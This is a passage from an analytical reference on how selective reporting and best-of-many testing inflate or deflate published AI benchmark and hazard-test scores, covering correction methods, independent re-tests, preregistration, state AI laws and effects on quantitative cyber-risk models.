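An analyst can split the expected gain into a real part and an inflated part. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and $s$ the standard error of each measurement, with independent errors. The highest measured score exceeds the variants' average by $m_k\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$, of which

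$$\text{real improvement} = \frac{m_k\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{m_k\, s^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}.$$

The table applies this to 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| Spread of the variants' true scores | Total gain | Real improvement | Inflation by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 points | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

The total gain grows as the variants become more different, but the inflation shrinks, because the best score is more likely to belong to a variant that is actually better. Singh and colleagues describe the whole gain as selection bias and emphasise that it does not vanish with more votes. Treating the whole gain as bias is correct when comparing companies if only some of them can test many variants, because a company with a weaker set of models can then overtake one that submits a single model. But someone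 estimating what a released model can do should subtract only the inflation.

This reasoning holds only if the developer releases the variant that earned the score. Singh and colleagues note that the version on Arena's leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one the public can use. If a developer publishes the best variant's score and releases an average variant, the entire gain is error. For a dangerous ability, the equivalent would be publishing the least capable variant's score and releasing a more capable variant.

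An improvement can also be real but narrow. Singh and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of Arena data, and the models' win rate against a standard opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-like prompts. The models did no better on a general knowledge test. LMArena replied that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Still, a developer that repeatedly chooses variants by their scores on one test may end up with a model that is good mainly at that test.

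### The file-drawer number

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tested. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal faced the same problem with unpublished experiments, so in his 1979 paper *The "File Drawer Problem" and Tolerance for Null Results*, he asked how many unpublished studies with an average result of zero would have to exist to make a significant combined result insignificant.

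The calculation needs only the studies' z-statistics. If $n$ published studies have z-statistics that sum to $Z$, their combined z-statistic is $Z/\sqrt{n}$. Adding $X$ unpublished studies that average zero leaves the sum unchanged but increases the number of studies, so the combined statistic becomes $Z/\sqrt{n+X}$. Setting this equal to 1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided p-value of 0.05, and solving for $X$ gives the file-drawer number:

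$$X = \frac{Z^2}{1.645^2} - n.$$

The z-statistics of the six published drug trials in the funnel-plot example add up to 15.8, so the file-drawer number is 15.8²/2.706 − 6, or about 86. Only three trials are missing in that example, so the conclusion that the drug works holds.

The assumption that unpublished studies average zero favors the published ones. If the drug did nothing and journals published only significant positive results, the rejected trials would have an average z-statistic slightly below zero, about -0.06, and about 53 of them would be enough. The number also concerns only whether there is any effect, so a large number does not rule out an exaggerated estimate, as this example shows.

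### Counting hidden variants

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, adapt Rosenthal's idea to the case where a developer publishes the best of several variants. For a model that leads a competitor's on a leaderboard, they calculate how many variants the developer could have tested privately before the lead stops being statistically significant. Like the sensitivity analyses of Copas and others, the method does not estimate how much selection took place.

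The hypothesis to reject is that none of the developer's variants, published or hidden, is truly better than the competitor. Write $\mu_v$ for the true score of variant $v$ and $\mu_q$ for that of the competitor:

$$H_0: \max_{v \le k} \mu_v \le \mu_q.$$

Many sets of true scores satisfy this hypothesis. Yang and Chen prove that a misleading lead is most likely when every variant is exactly as good as the competitor, because a worse variant is less likely to get a very high score and the hypothesis rules out better ones. A p-value calculated with equal true scores is therefore valid whatever the hidden scores are.

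The next step is to find how often the best of $k$ equally good variants would beat the competitor by some margin $m$. The method measures scores in standard errors and uses two correlations, $\rho_w$ between the scores of two variants and $\rho_b$ between a variant and the competitor. It splits each variant's lead into a part $G$ that all the variants share, since they resemble each other and face the same competitor, and a part of its own. $G$ is normal with mean zero and variance $1+\rho_w-2\rho_b$. Write $q(g)$ for the chance that a single variant's lead stays below $m$ when the shared part equals $g$, and $M$ for the best variant's lead. Then

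$$q(g) = \Phi\big((m-g)/\sqrt{1-\rho_w}\big), \qquad \Pr(M>m) = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[q(G)^k\big].$$

The chance that every variant's lead stays below $m$ is $q(g)^k$. Averaging this over the possible values of $G$ and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one lead is larger than $m$.

The analyst then finds the largest $k$ for which this probability is at most 0.05. Because this $k$ depends on $\rho_w$, which outsiders cannot observe, Yang and Chen calculate it for every plausible value of $\rho_w$ and report a curve.

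Their main example is the top-ranked model on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. The model's lead over its competitor is 2.61 standard errors, and $\rho_b$ is 0.567. If the developer tested only one variant, the p-value is 0.005. If it tested 27 variants whose scores had a correlation of 0.56, the p-value rises to about 0.07, which is no longer significant.

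| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Hidden variants the claim can tolerate |
|---|---|
| No assumption | 11 |
| 0.42 | 13 |
| 0.56 | 17 |
| 0.69 | 27 |

The first row uses the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of variants and is valid for any correlation.

The curve requires the lowest correlation between any two variants, not the average. If a developer tests ten near-identical variants and one very different one, the average correlation is high, but the different one gives the developer an extra, nearly independent chance of a lucky score.

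The curve also relies on estimates from the published model's own results, such as the standard error of its lead, and selection may have distorted these too. After allowing for that, Yang and Chen found that a correlation of 0.56 permits only eight hidden variants, and that 27 would require a correlation of at least 0.85.

### Which correlation to use

Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen2.5 model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems). The typical correlation between two versions was 0.90 when the researchers pooled all the questions, but 0.46 for the equally weighted average of benchmark scores that leaderboards of this kind use to rank models.

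The difference comes from GSM8K, which has only 8.6% of the questions. Its score is therefore much noisier and contributes 91% of the variance of the average. The variants' correlation is 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. Weighting these correlations by each benchmark's share of the variance gives 0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.94, or 0.45, close to the measured 0.46. Pooling the questions instead gives most of the weight to MMLU.

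For the best of 27 variants, the inflation is 0.6 or 1.5 standard errors, depending on which correlation is used. The lower correlation is right for a score that averages the two benchmarks if chance determines which individual questions appear on the test. Yang and Chen also tried assuming that chance determines which of MMLU's 57 subjects appear, which makes MMLU much noisier and raises the correlation for the average to 0.92. Before choosing a correlation, an analyst therefore has to decide what would change if the test were repeated.

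The correlation between variants also depends on how they were trained. Three larger families each had 20 variants that differed in training data, training length and other settings, and at least one pair in each family had a correlation as low as 0.42 to 0.45. Variants that Yang and Chen trained on people's preferences between answers barely differed, and their typical correlation was 0.81. Developers don't publish how they produced their discarded variants, so readers can't assume that any of these values holds for a system card.

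Tests in system cards often have few tasks, and developers report many of these tests separately, so an analyst should use the correlation for each test. If a hazard test resembles GSM8K more than MMLU, because the model has to work out a solution and can fail at any step, its correlation may be nearer to 0.4 than to 0.9. This is a guess, since nobody has measured the correlation on such tests.

### The audit of 394 claims

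Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the older leaderboard. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

The next table shows the three remaining claims and two from a newer version of the leaderboard. It uses 27 hidden variants because Singh and colleagues documented that many for Meta, although on Arena. There is no evidence that the developers on this leaderboard tested that many.

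| Claim | Lead in standard errors | Significant with one variant | Significant with 27, any correlation | Significant with 27, correlation of at least 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, rank 1 | 2.61 | Yes | No | No |
| Older version, rank 2 | 3.26 | Yes | Yes | Model does not apply |
| Older version, rank 3 | 1.81 | Yes | No | No |
| Newer version, rank 1 | 2.44 | Yes | No | No |
| Newer version, rank 4 | 3.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

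The statistical model does not apply to the second claim because the two competing AI models are near-copies, with a correlation of 0.87. The third claim fails if the developer tested three or more variants.

Risk analysts care more about whether a score is safely below a hazard threshold than about which model leads. They can make the same calculation with the threshold in place of the competitor. Suppose a developer publishes a score of 16% on 50 dangerous tasks, and the threshold is 35%. A model at the threshold would score 16% or lower 0.25% of the time. If the variants' scores are independent, the developer could have tested about 20 variants before a score this low became unsurprising. If the scores have a correlation of 0.46, it could have tested more than 30. A model at the threshold would score 22% or lower 3.4% of the time, so a published score of 22% stops being convincing if the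 developer tested even two independent variants.

The method assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores. Developers often train new variants in response to earlier variants' scores, and Yang and Chen say their guarantee does not cover this. A tolerance of 20 variants should therefore not reassure an analyst who has reason to think the developer trained its model to score low on that test.

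### SIREN: correcting the score before publication

A developer doesn't need a sensitivity curve for its own model, because it has all the scores. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose SIREN, a method that lets a developer account for selection before publishing. They designed it for developers who try many prompts or sets of worked examples with one model, but the same steps could apply to model variants.

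1. The developer finishes its search and fixes a shortlist of candidates. It sets aside a pool of tasks that played no part in the search.
2. It divides the pool at random into two halves and scores every candidate on one half.
3. It converts these scores into weights, so that better candidates count for more. A candidate with score $s_k$ gets the weight $e^{s_k/\tau}/\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the best.
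4. It scores every candidate on the other half and takes the weighted average.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random splits, ten in the experiments, and averages the results.

A lucky answer in one half can raise a candidate's weight but not the score the developer reports from the other half. SIREN then calculates a confidence interval that accounts for each task's influence on both the weights and the final scores.

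Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on 11 openly available models answering mathematics and law questions. They searched for prompts in two ways, random search and a program called DSPy, each with four search budgets. The table compares SIREN with reporting the highest score on the whole pool. Errors are in percentage points, relative to a reference value the researchers computed from many thousands of random splits. The last two columns count how often each method correctly identified whether the search had improved on the default prompt.

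| Subject and search | Error, highest score | Error, SIREN | Correct, highest score | Correct, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random | +3.06 | -0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | -0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | -0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

These results are less decisive than they look because the reference value is what SIREN is designed to estimate, the average performance under its own weights. With scores between 0 and 1 and the researchers' choice of $\tau = 1$, those weights are nearly equal. For example, two candidates scoring 0.35 and 0.25 get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. SIREN's figure is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist. The best candidate may score above that average because it really is better, but the difference is counted as an error in the table.

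Zhang and colleagues checked for inflation from noise by comparing each method with its own target on fresh data. The highest score had an average error of 0.22 points and SIREN 0.24, and both identified the correct direction in 165 of 176 cases. So noise inflated the highest scores very little in these experiments, and most of the gap in the table reflects the choice of what to report. Inflation this small is plausible when similar prompts are tested on the same model and questions, because their scores should be highly correlated.

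For a hazard test, averaging over the shortlist would understate the danger. An attacker will use the prompt that works best, so a developer trying to draw out a model's full ability should estimate what that prompt achieves. The developer can choose the best prompt on half of the tasks and report its score on the other half. Zhang and colleagues included this simpler method in their comparisons. In a separate simulation, they found that when the candidates were almost equally good, confidence intervals from picking a single winner contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, compared with about 95% for SIREN's smoother weights. Running SIREN with a much smaller $\tau$ could bring the estimate close to the best prompt's score while keeping most of the improvement in the intervals.

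Outsiders cannot apply either method using a system card, because both require every candidate's result on every task. Even a developer can correct only for selection among the candidates on its shortlist. If the developer has already discarded the variants with the most alarming scores, splitting the tasks will give an accurate estimate only for the variants that remain.

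## What can independent tests and mandatory reports reveal about the selection?

The corrections so far rely on the scores a developer chose to publish and on assumptions about the rest. Outsiders can collect more evidence by testing the same models, and governments can require developers to report more.

### Eight scores on a science test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model it had tested among those released between 2023 and 2025.

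| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference in points | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | -0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
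| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | -2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch treated its own score as the truth and divided each difference by its own standard error. The smallest p-value was 0.32, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

The eight differences average +0.7 points. If Epoch's errors are the only source of noise, the standard error is about 1.0 and the 95% confidence interval runs from -1.2 to +2.5. Pooling the differences makes the test more sensitive, giving it an 80% chance of detecting an average inflation of about 2.7 points. For a single model, the inflation would have to be between 6 and 9 points to give the same chance of detection.

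Epoch's standard errors are about as large as the error from drawing a fresh set of 198 questions. But Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so much of that error should cancel out when their scores are compared. However, Epoch's calculation ignores the noise in the developers' own runs. The spread of the eight differences reflects both effects and implies a standard error of only about 0.6 for the average.

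Mistral did not publish a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Without that score, the average difference is +1.1 points, six of the seven differences are positive, and their spread gives a p-value of about 0.02. This hints at slight overstatement, but the analysis was done after the fact on only seven numbers. One point is about two of the 198 questions, and a developer may know better than Epoch how to run its own model.

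### Accurate scores and missing ones

Epoch could compare scores only where a published score existed. If a developer had run GPQA, disliked the result and kept it private, its model would have been missing from the table unless a third party had published a score, as happened with Mistral. The comparison therefore shows that published scores on one popular test are accurate to within a few points, but not how many other tests the developers ran.

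Repeating a test can remove only the part of the bias that comes from luck. In the hazard-threshold example with varying true rates, those rates average 30% and the published scores average 25.2%. If outsiders repeated every published test with fresh tasks, their scores would average 25.9%, removing 0.8 points of the 4.8-point bias. The other 4 points would remain because outsiders never see the tests on which the model really is more dangerous. Reusing the developer's tasks would remove even less, since any luck in the choice of tasks would stay in the score.

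Andrews and Kasy's replication method could in principle get more information from the same reruns by counting the scores that cross the threshold in each direction. In this example, if outsiders repeated 100 published tests, about 4 scores would fall below the threshold and about 11 would rise above it. That imbalance suggests selection, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about 12% of the time. Even 100 reruns, far more than any system card would allow, would therefore not be enough to establish whether the developer had withheld high scores.

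A developer's score and a rerun can also differ without any selection. In a newsletter post on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI reported that changing the prompt and the randomness setting moved the average GPQA score of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, between 74% and 80%. With 198 questions, that range is not statistically significant. The effects are larger for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, switching the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems.

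IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 percentage points. It also describes researchers rerunning tests from HELM, a public leaderboard. Most results matched, and the researchers traced the mismatches to procedural defects. An outsider whose score differs from the developer's by 10 points should therefore look for a difference in set-up before suspecting the developer of picking its best run.

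### Highlighted benchmarks on a common scale

Another approach is to ask whether models look better on the benchmarks that developers like to report than on those they ignore. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the comparison needs a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and fitted

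$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year.

To look for gaming or selective reporting, the researchers split benchmarks into two groups, calling a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the groups would be similarly difficult, which left nine that developers had reported and ten that they had not. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. One benchmark had to appear in both groups to keep the estimates on the same scale, and they repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

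Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The paper equates this to a sixth of a year of progress, though it is closer to a fifth at the paper's own rate of 0.55 units a year. Differences this large were common when the researchers split the benchmarks at random, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 and an average of 0.22.

The result is compatible with either no selection or a fair amount of it. The average p-value implies that the difference would have had to reach roughly 0.2 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. A positive result would also have been hard to interpret, because developers could produce the same gap by training models for the tests they report.

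The test also sorts benchmarks rather than individual results, so if a developer published its score on a benchmark for one model and withheld it for the next, the benchmark counted as reported for both. This kind of omission matters most to someone reading a system card, and the analysis was not designed to find it. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the work and employs two of the five researchers, though the team published its code.

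The scale itself may be more useful than this first application. Funnel plots of a system card fail mainly because its tests differ in difficulty, and a common scale removes that difference. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 2, one with difficulty 2.0 and the other 1.5. A score of 35% on the harder test implies a capability of 1.69, and a score of 60% on the easier one implies 1.70, so the results agree. An analyst could convert all of a card's scores this way and check whether the remaining differences depend on the number of tasks in each test.

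This requires outside scores from several models on each test, which are scarcest for dangerous abilities. Of the 38 benchmarks, only Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, directly measures a dangerous ability. A single number also doesn't capture specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, so a surprising score may reflect a model's particular strengths.

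### What a larger comparison would need

Epoch's eight comparisons are a small sample, but few others are public. In the Evaluation Cards audit, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups in which separate organisations had measured the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these groups (51.9%). Such differences appear in only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporter, probably because many of those pairs have no directly comparable scores.

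The 5% threshold does not account for sampling error. If two organisations tested a model with a true success rate of 75% on separate samples of 200 questions, their scores would differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. The count of large gaps also does not record which source reported the higher score, so it cannot show whether developers report inflated scores. It mainly shows that scores from different sources are hard to compare.

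The audit found that developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones. But the corpus consists largely of public benchmarks that anyone can run, so the low safety figure can't be extended to the in-house tests on which developers base their judgements about biological weapons.

More pairs of developer and independent scores exist. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) start from 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover only about 10% of the possible combinations. They found 824 scores by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, for models and benchmarks on which the developer had also reported. They used these to study how to weight repeated measurements, but an analyst could use the same pairs to repeat Epoch's comparison with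 a hundred times as many scores.

Lin and Lin also tested how much selective reporting could distort model rankings. They needed complete data, so they used an older, nearly complete set of results for 30 model configurations on 143 tasks. They hid some of the scores, ranked the models using the rest, and checked how well the ranking agreed with the models' order on tasks they had set aside. In the random condition, every score was equally likely to stay. In the others, they gave each score a weight of $e^{\beta z}$, where $z$ is how far the score lies from the average for its task, in standard deviations. With $\beta = 2$, a score one standard deviation above average gets about 55 times the weight of a score one standard deviation below.

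The table shows the rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement.

| Scores kept | At random | Mostly high scores ($\beta = 2$) | Mostly low scores ($\beta = -2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Agreement is low throughout because the tasks vary so much. Still, a random quarter of the scores produced a better ranking than three-quarters chosen mostly for being high. A method that gave all the benchmarks equal weight lost about as much agreement, so changing the weights did not help much.

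The selection rule in this experiment is invented and severe, and Lin and Lin say that the real reporting process remains unidentified. Rankings are a lenient test for someone estimating risk, because if every developer hid its worst results to the same degree, the ranking could stay the same while every published hazard score was too low.

### Outside tests of dangerous abilities

The evidence on dangerous abilities consists of individual cases, and the gaps between developers' and outsiders' figures are larger than on GPQA. The most striking case is Claude Sonnet 3.6's score on machine-learning research tasks, where METR's figure was 30 points above Anthropic's. That gap is more than ten times the largest in Epoch's table. Anthropic's figure was the lower one on this hazard test, whereas developers' figures were slightly higher than Epoch's on GPQA, a science quiz where a high score is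 good publicity. These results suggest a pattern but do not establish one, because the METR comparison is a single hand-picked case and weak elicitation explains its gap without any selection.

Outside testers have examined several models that developers also wrote about. By early 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests for dangerous capabilities, had published results for four language models and run several tests before the models were released. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 20 evaluation reports, scored three documents on OpenAI's o1 from 0 to 2 for how fully they explained their methods and context. The institute's report got 1.25, OpenAI's system card 0.89 and METR's report 0.78, so outside reports are not always more informative than the developer's own.

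Two items on that scale matter especially for comparing scores. The 20 reports averaged 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for explaining how the testers were chosen and paid. If a tester's score is lower than the developer's, readers need to know whether the tester had weeks with an unrestricted model or a few days with a filtered one. Without that information, a low outside score may look like confirmation that a model is safe.

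Selection can affect outside tests too. If testers need the developer's approval to publish, as OpenAI's do for tests before a release, the published results may agree because those that disagreed were left out. Outsiders who pay for their own tests after release avoid this problem, but they can usually test only the version with safeguards.

### Registering evaluations in advance

None of these comparisons produces a list of the tests a developer ran. In medicine, advance registration of trials provides such a list, which made Turner and colleagues' antidepressant comparison possible.

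System cards have no equivalent. Carro, Burnell and colleagues observe in *PREP-Eval* that the largest developers explain very little in recent cards about why they chose the benchmarks they included, or whether they also ran others. The Evaluation Cards audit by Reuel and colleagues included a field for a registration link, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

A register of tests would let an analyst estimate the chance of publication directly. If, to use invented numbers, a register listed 20 hacking tests that a developer ran on a model and the system card reported 12 of them, the estimate would be 60%.

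| Kind of test | Registered | Published | Chance of publication | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 10 | 9 | 90% | 20% |
| Simulated break-ins | 10 | 3 | 30% | 50% |

The 12 published scores average 27.5%. But fewer than a third of the registered break-in tests were published, so the analyst weights each score by 1 divided by its chance of publication. The weighted average is 35%, which is the hazard threshold in the earlier examples.

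The weighting corrects for the developer's preference for publishing short tests, which the register shows. It does not correct for a preference for publishing low scores among the break-in tests, because the register doesn't list results. If the developer left out seven break-in tests because the model did well on them, the 35% estimate is still too low. The number of registered tests still limits the possible error. With eight scores unknown, the average of all 20 must lie between 16.5% and 56.5%. The Copas-Jackson bound, which needs the share of tests published, gives a narrower limit. If the tests are about the same size and their scores have a spread of 16.3 points, publishing 12 of 20 can shift the average by at most 10.5 points.

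Existing proposals mostly register less than a full list of tests. PREP-Eval asks evaluators to write down their goals, design and analysis before they run a test, and to explain any later changes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives full credit only if a developer states whether it registered in advance how it would interpret the results, either publicly or with a credible third party. Both make it harder to change a hazard threshold after seeing a score, but neither would reveal a test that the developer never registered or mentioned.

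*AI Model Registries* (2024) comes closest to proposing a full list of evaluations. It recommends that national governments keep a database of advanced AI models and require developers to report to it before release. Each entry would include "the mechanism and results of any model evaluations or benchmarks" that the developer conducted, and would be reviewed twice a year. If regulators enforced this literally, they would have the results as well as the number of evaluations, as the FDA does, and would not need most of the methods in this reference.

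*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests should be registered because they are cheap. Researchers can try one set-up after another until one gives the answer they want, and readers will see only the last. The paper is responding to the economist John Horton and colleagues, whom it quotes as doubting the benefit of registration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Yang and Chen's calculations about hidden variants support the paper's argument.

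The low cost of AI tests does make cheating easier, though. A drug company cannot quietly run a trial on 500 patients and then decide whether to register it, but an AI developer can run a hacking test overnight on its own computers and register it the next morning only if it likes the score. The paper's template tries to prevent this by asking researchers to disclose how many prompts and which models they tried in pilot runs. That works only if they are honest or someone else can inspect their records.

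### What the law requires

Laws could provide the inspection. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report before releasing one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report must include summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of any third-party evaluators. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes lighter reporting requirements for developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

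A duty to summarise a risk assessment is weaker than a duty to list every test in it. A developer that ran five hacking tests and based its conclusion on three could truthfully summarise the assessment without mentioning the other two. The law would guarantee some account of the risk, which is better than the silence the Future of Life Institute found for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, but it would not give analysts the number of tests run.

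Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to the committee's analysis, an amendment removed these assessments from public disclosure, and CalMatters reports that they are exempt from the state's Public Records Act. Outside researchers therefore could not use them as Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files.

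New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template as California's law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the California, New York and EU rules all require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them, through documents such as system cards and risk assessments.

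The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts more weight on testing. According to Carro and colleagues, two of whom work at the EU's AI Office, developers that sign the code must run state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to each systemic risk and draw on independent sources when designing them. This addresses the problem of tests that developers never run, which no statistical correction can solve. However, running a test and publishing its result are separate duties, and an outside analyst benefits only from the second.

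Official guidance on reporting has a similar gap. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by a network of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators explain their methods, give confidence intervals and declare conflicts of interest. It also lists good reasons to withhold details, such as test questions that would help someone build a weapon. Its recommendations don't include disclosing the number of tests behind a report, although doing so would not help an attacker.

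Illinois goes further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the audit's results.

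The required audit checks compliance, so what it reveals about selection will probably depend on what the developer has promised in the safety framework it writes for itself. If the framework commits the developer to reporting every evaluation of a given danger, the auditor can compare the company's internal records with its system card. Without that commitment, a developer may be able to leave out three tests and still comply. A developer that wanted to reassure outsiders could add the commitment and ask the auditor to publish how many evaluations of each danger the developer ran and how many it reported.

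## How should selected and missing results change a risk estimate?

An analyst who knows how many tests a developer ran still has to decide how far the published scores should move a risk estimate. That depends on how the estimate uses the scores and on what the analyst believed before seeing them.

### How a score enters a risk model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project. Each model estimates an expected loss in dollars per year:

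$$\text{expected loss} = N \times A \times D \times \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B).$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, and $D$ the damage from a successful attack. The last term is the chance that an attempt succeeds, split into steps $s_i$ such as breaking into a network and moving around inside it. The researchers matched each step to one of two hacking benchmarks, and $B$ is the AI model's result on that benchmark. $N$, $A$ and $D$ also each depend on the model's result on one of the two.

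Nobody has data linking benchmark results to real crime, so the researchers asked experts for estimates. According to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a typical question was how likely a given attacker would be to carry out a given step against a given target, with help from an AI model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a stated difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered such questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert gave 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty, with a plausible range for each estimate. They discussed their answers and then estimated everything again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

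A similar pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked the hacking benchmark Cybench to a single factor, the chance of creating working malware. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, and lists Cybench among the benchmarks that could inform risk assessments.

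### Where a biased score would spread

In the SaferAI models, the analyst enters the hardest benchmark task that the AI model can solve. To get that input from a published score, the analyst has to judge how to treat missing results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported 55% on 37 Cybench tasks, or about 20 solved. Infrastructure problems had kept Anthropic from running the other five tasks in the full set of 42. Murray and colleagues assumed the model would have failed all five, which lowered its score to 48%.

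They then ranked the tasks by how long the fastest human team took and assumed that the model could solve the easiest 20. The human experts had considered only the tasks at ranks 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38, so the input was the task at rank 11, the hardest of these in the easiest 20. The researchers call this assumption conservative, and it is as a claim about ability, but it is optimistic for a risk estimate. If the model had solved four of the five missing tasks, its total would have been 24, and every factor linked to Cybench in the human experts' version would have moved up a level.

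A biased score can therefore change the risk estimate a lot or not at all. Any total from 11 to 23 solved tasks gives the same input, so hiding ten of them might not affect the estimate, but hiding even one could lower it if the total falls into a lower range.

The input for the other benchmark, BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities, is also sensitive to single results. An OpenAI agent had found five of the vulnerabilities, at difficulty ranks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The researchers add these ranks to get 113, then add up the ranks from the easiest task for as long as the sum doesn't exceed 113, which takes them to rank 14. Without the hardest of the five, the total would be 72 and they would stop at rank 11. The simulated experts had no estimates for tasks between ranks 3 and 14, so the input would fall from rank 14 to rank 3.

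An error in the score also affects several factors at once. If a score that is too low makes the estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage each 10% too low, the expected loss is 34% too low. Asking more experts doesn't correct this, because they all assume the same ability.

An analyst can account for doubt about the score by entering a probability for each level of ability into the models, instead of a single level. Suppose the experts' answers imply losses of $100 million a year at the level the published score indicates, $160 million at the next level and $300 million at the one after. If the analyst gives these levels probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected loss is $138 million a year.

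This adjustment is small compared with the disagreement between estimators. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of how much AI raises the risk exceeded the simulated experts' estimates, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. But the ranges they report reflect uncertainty about what a given ability implies for risk, and leave out uncertainty about whether the published score measures that ability.

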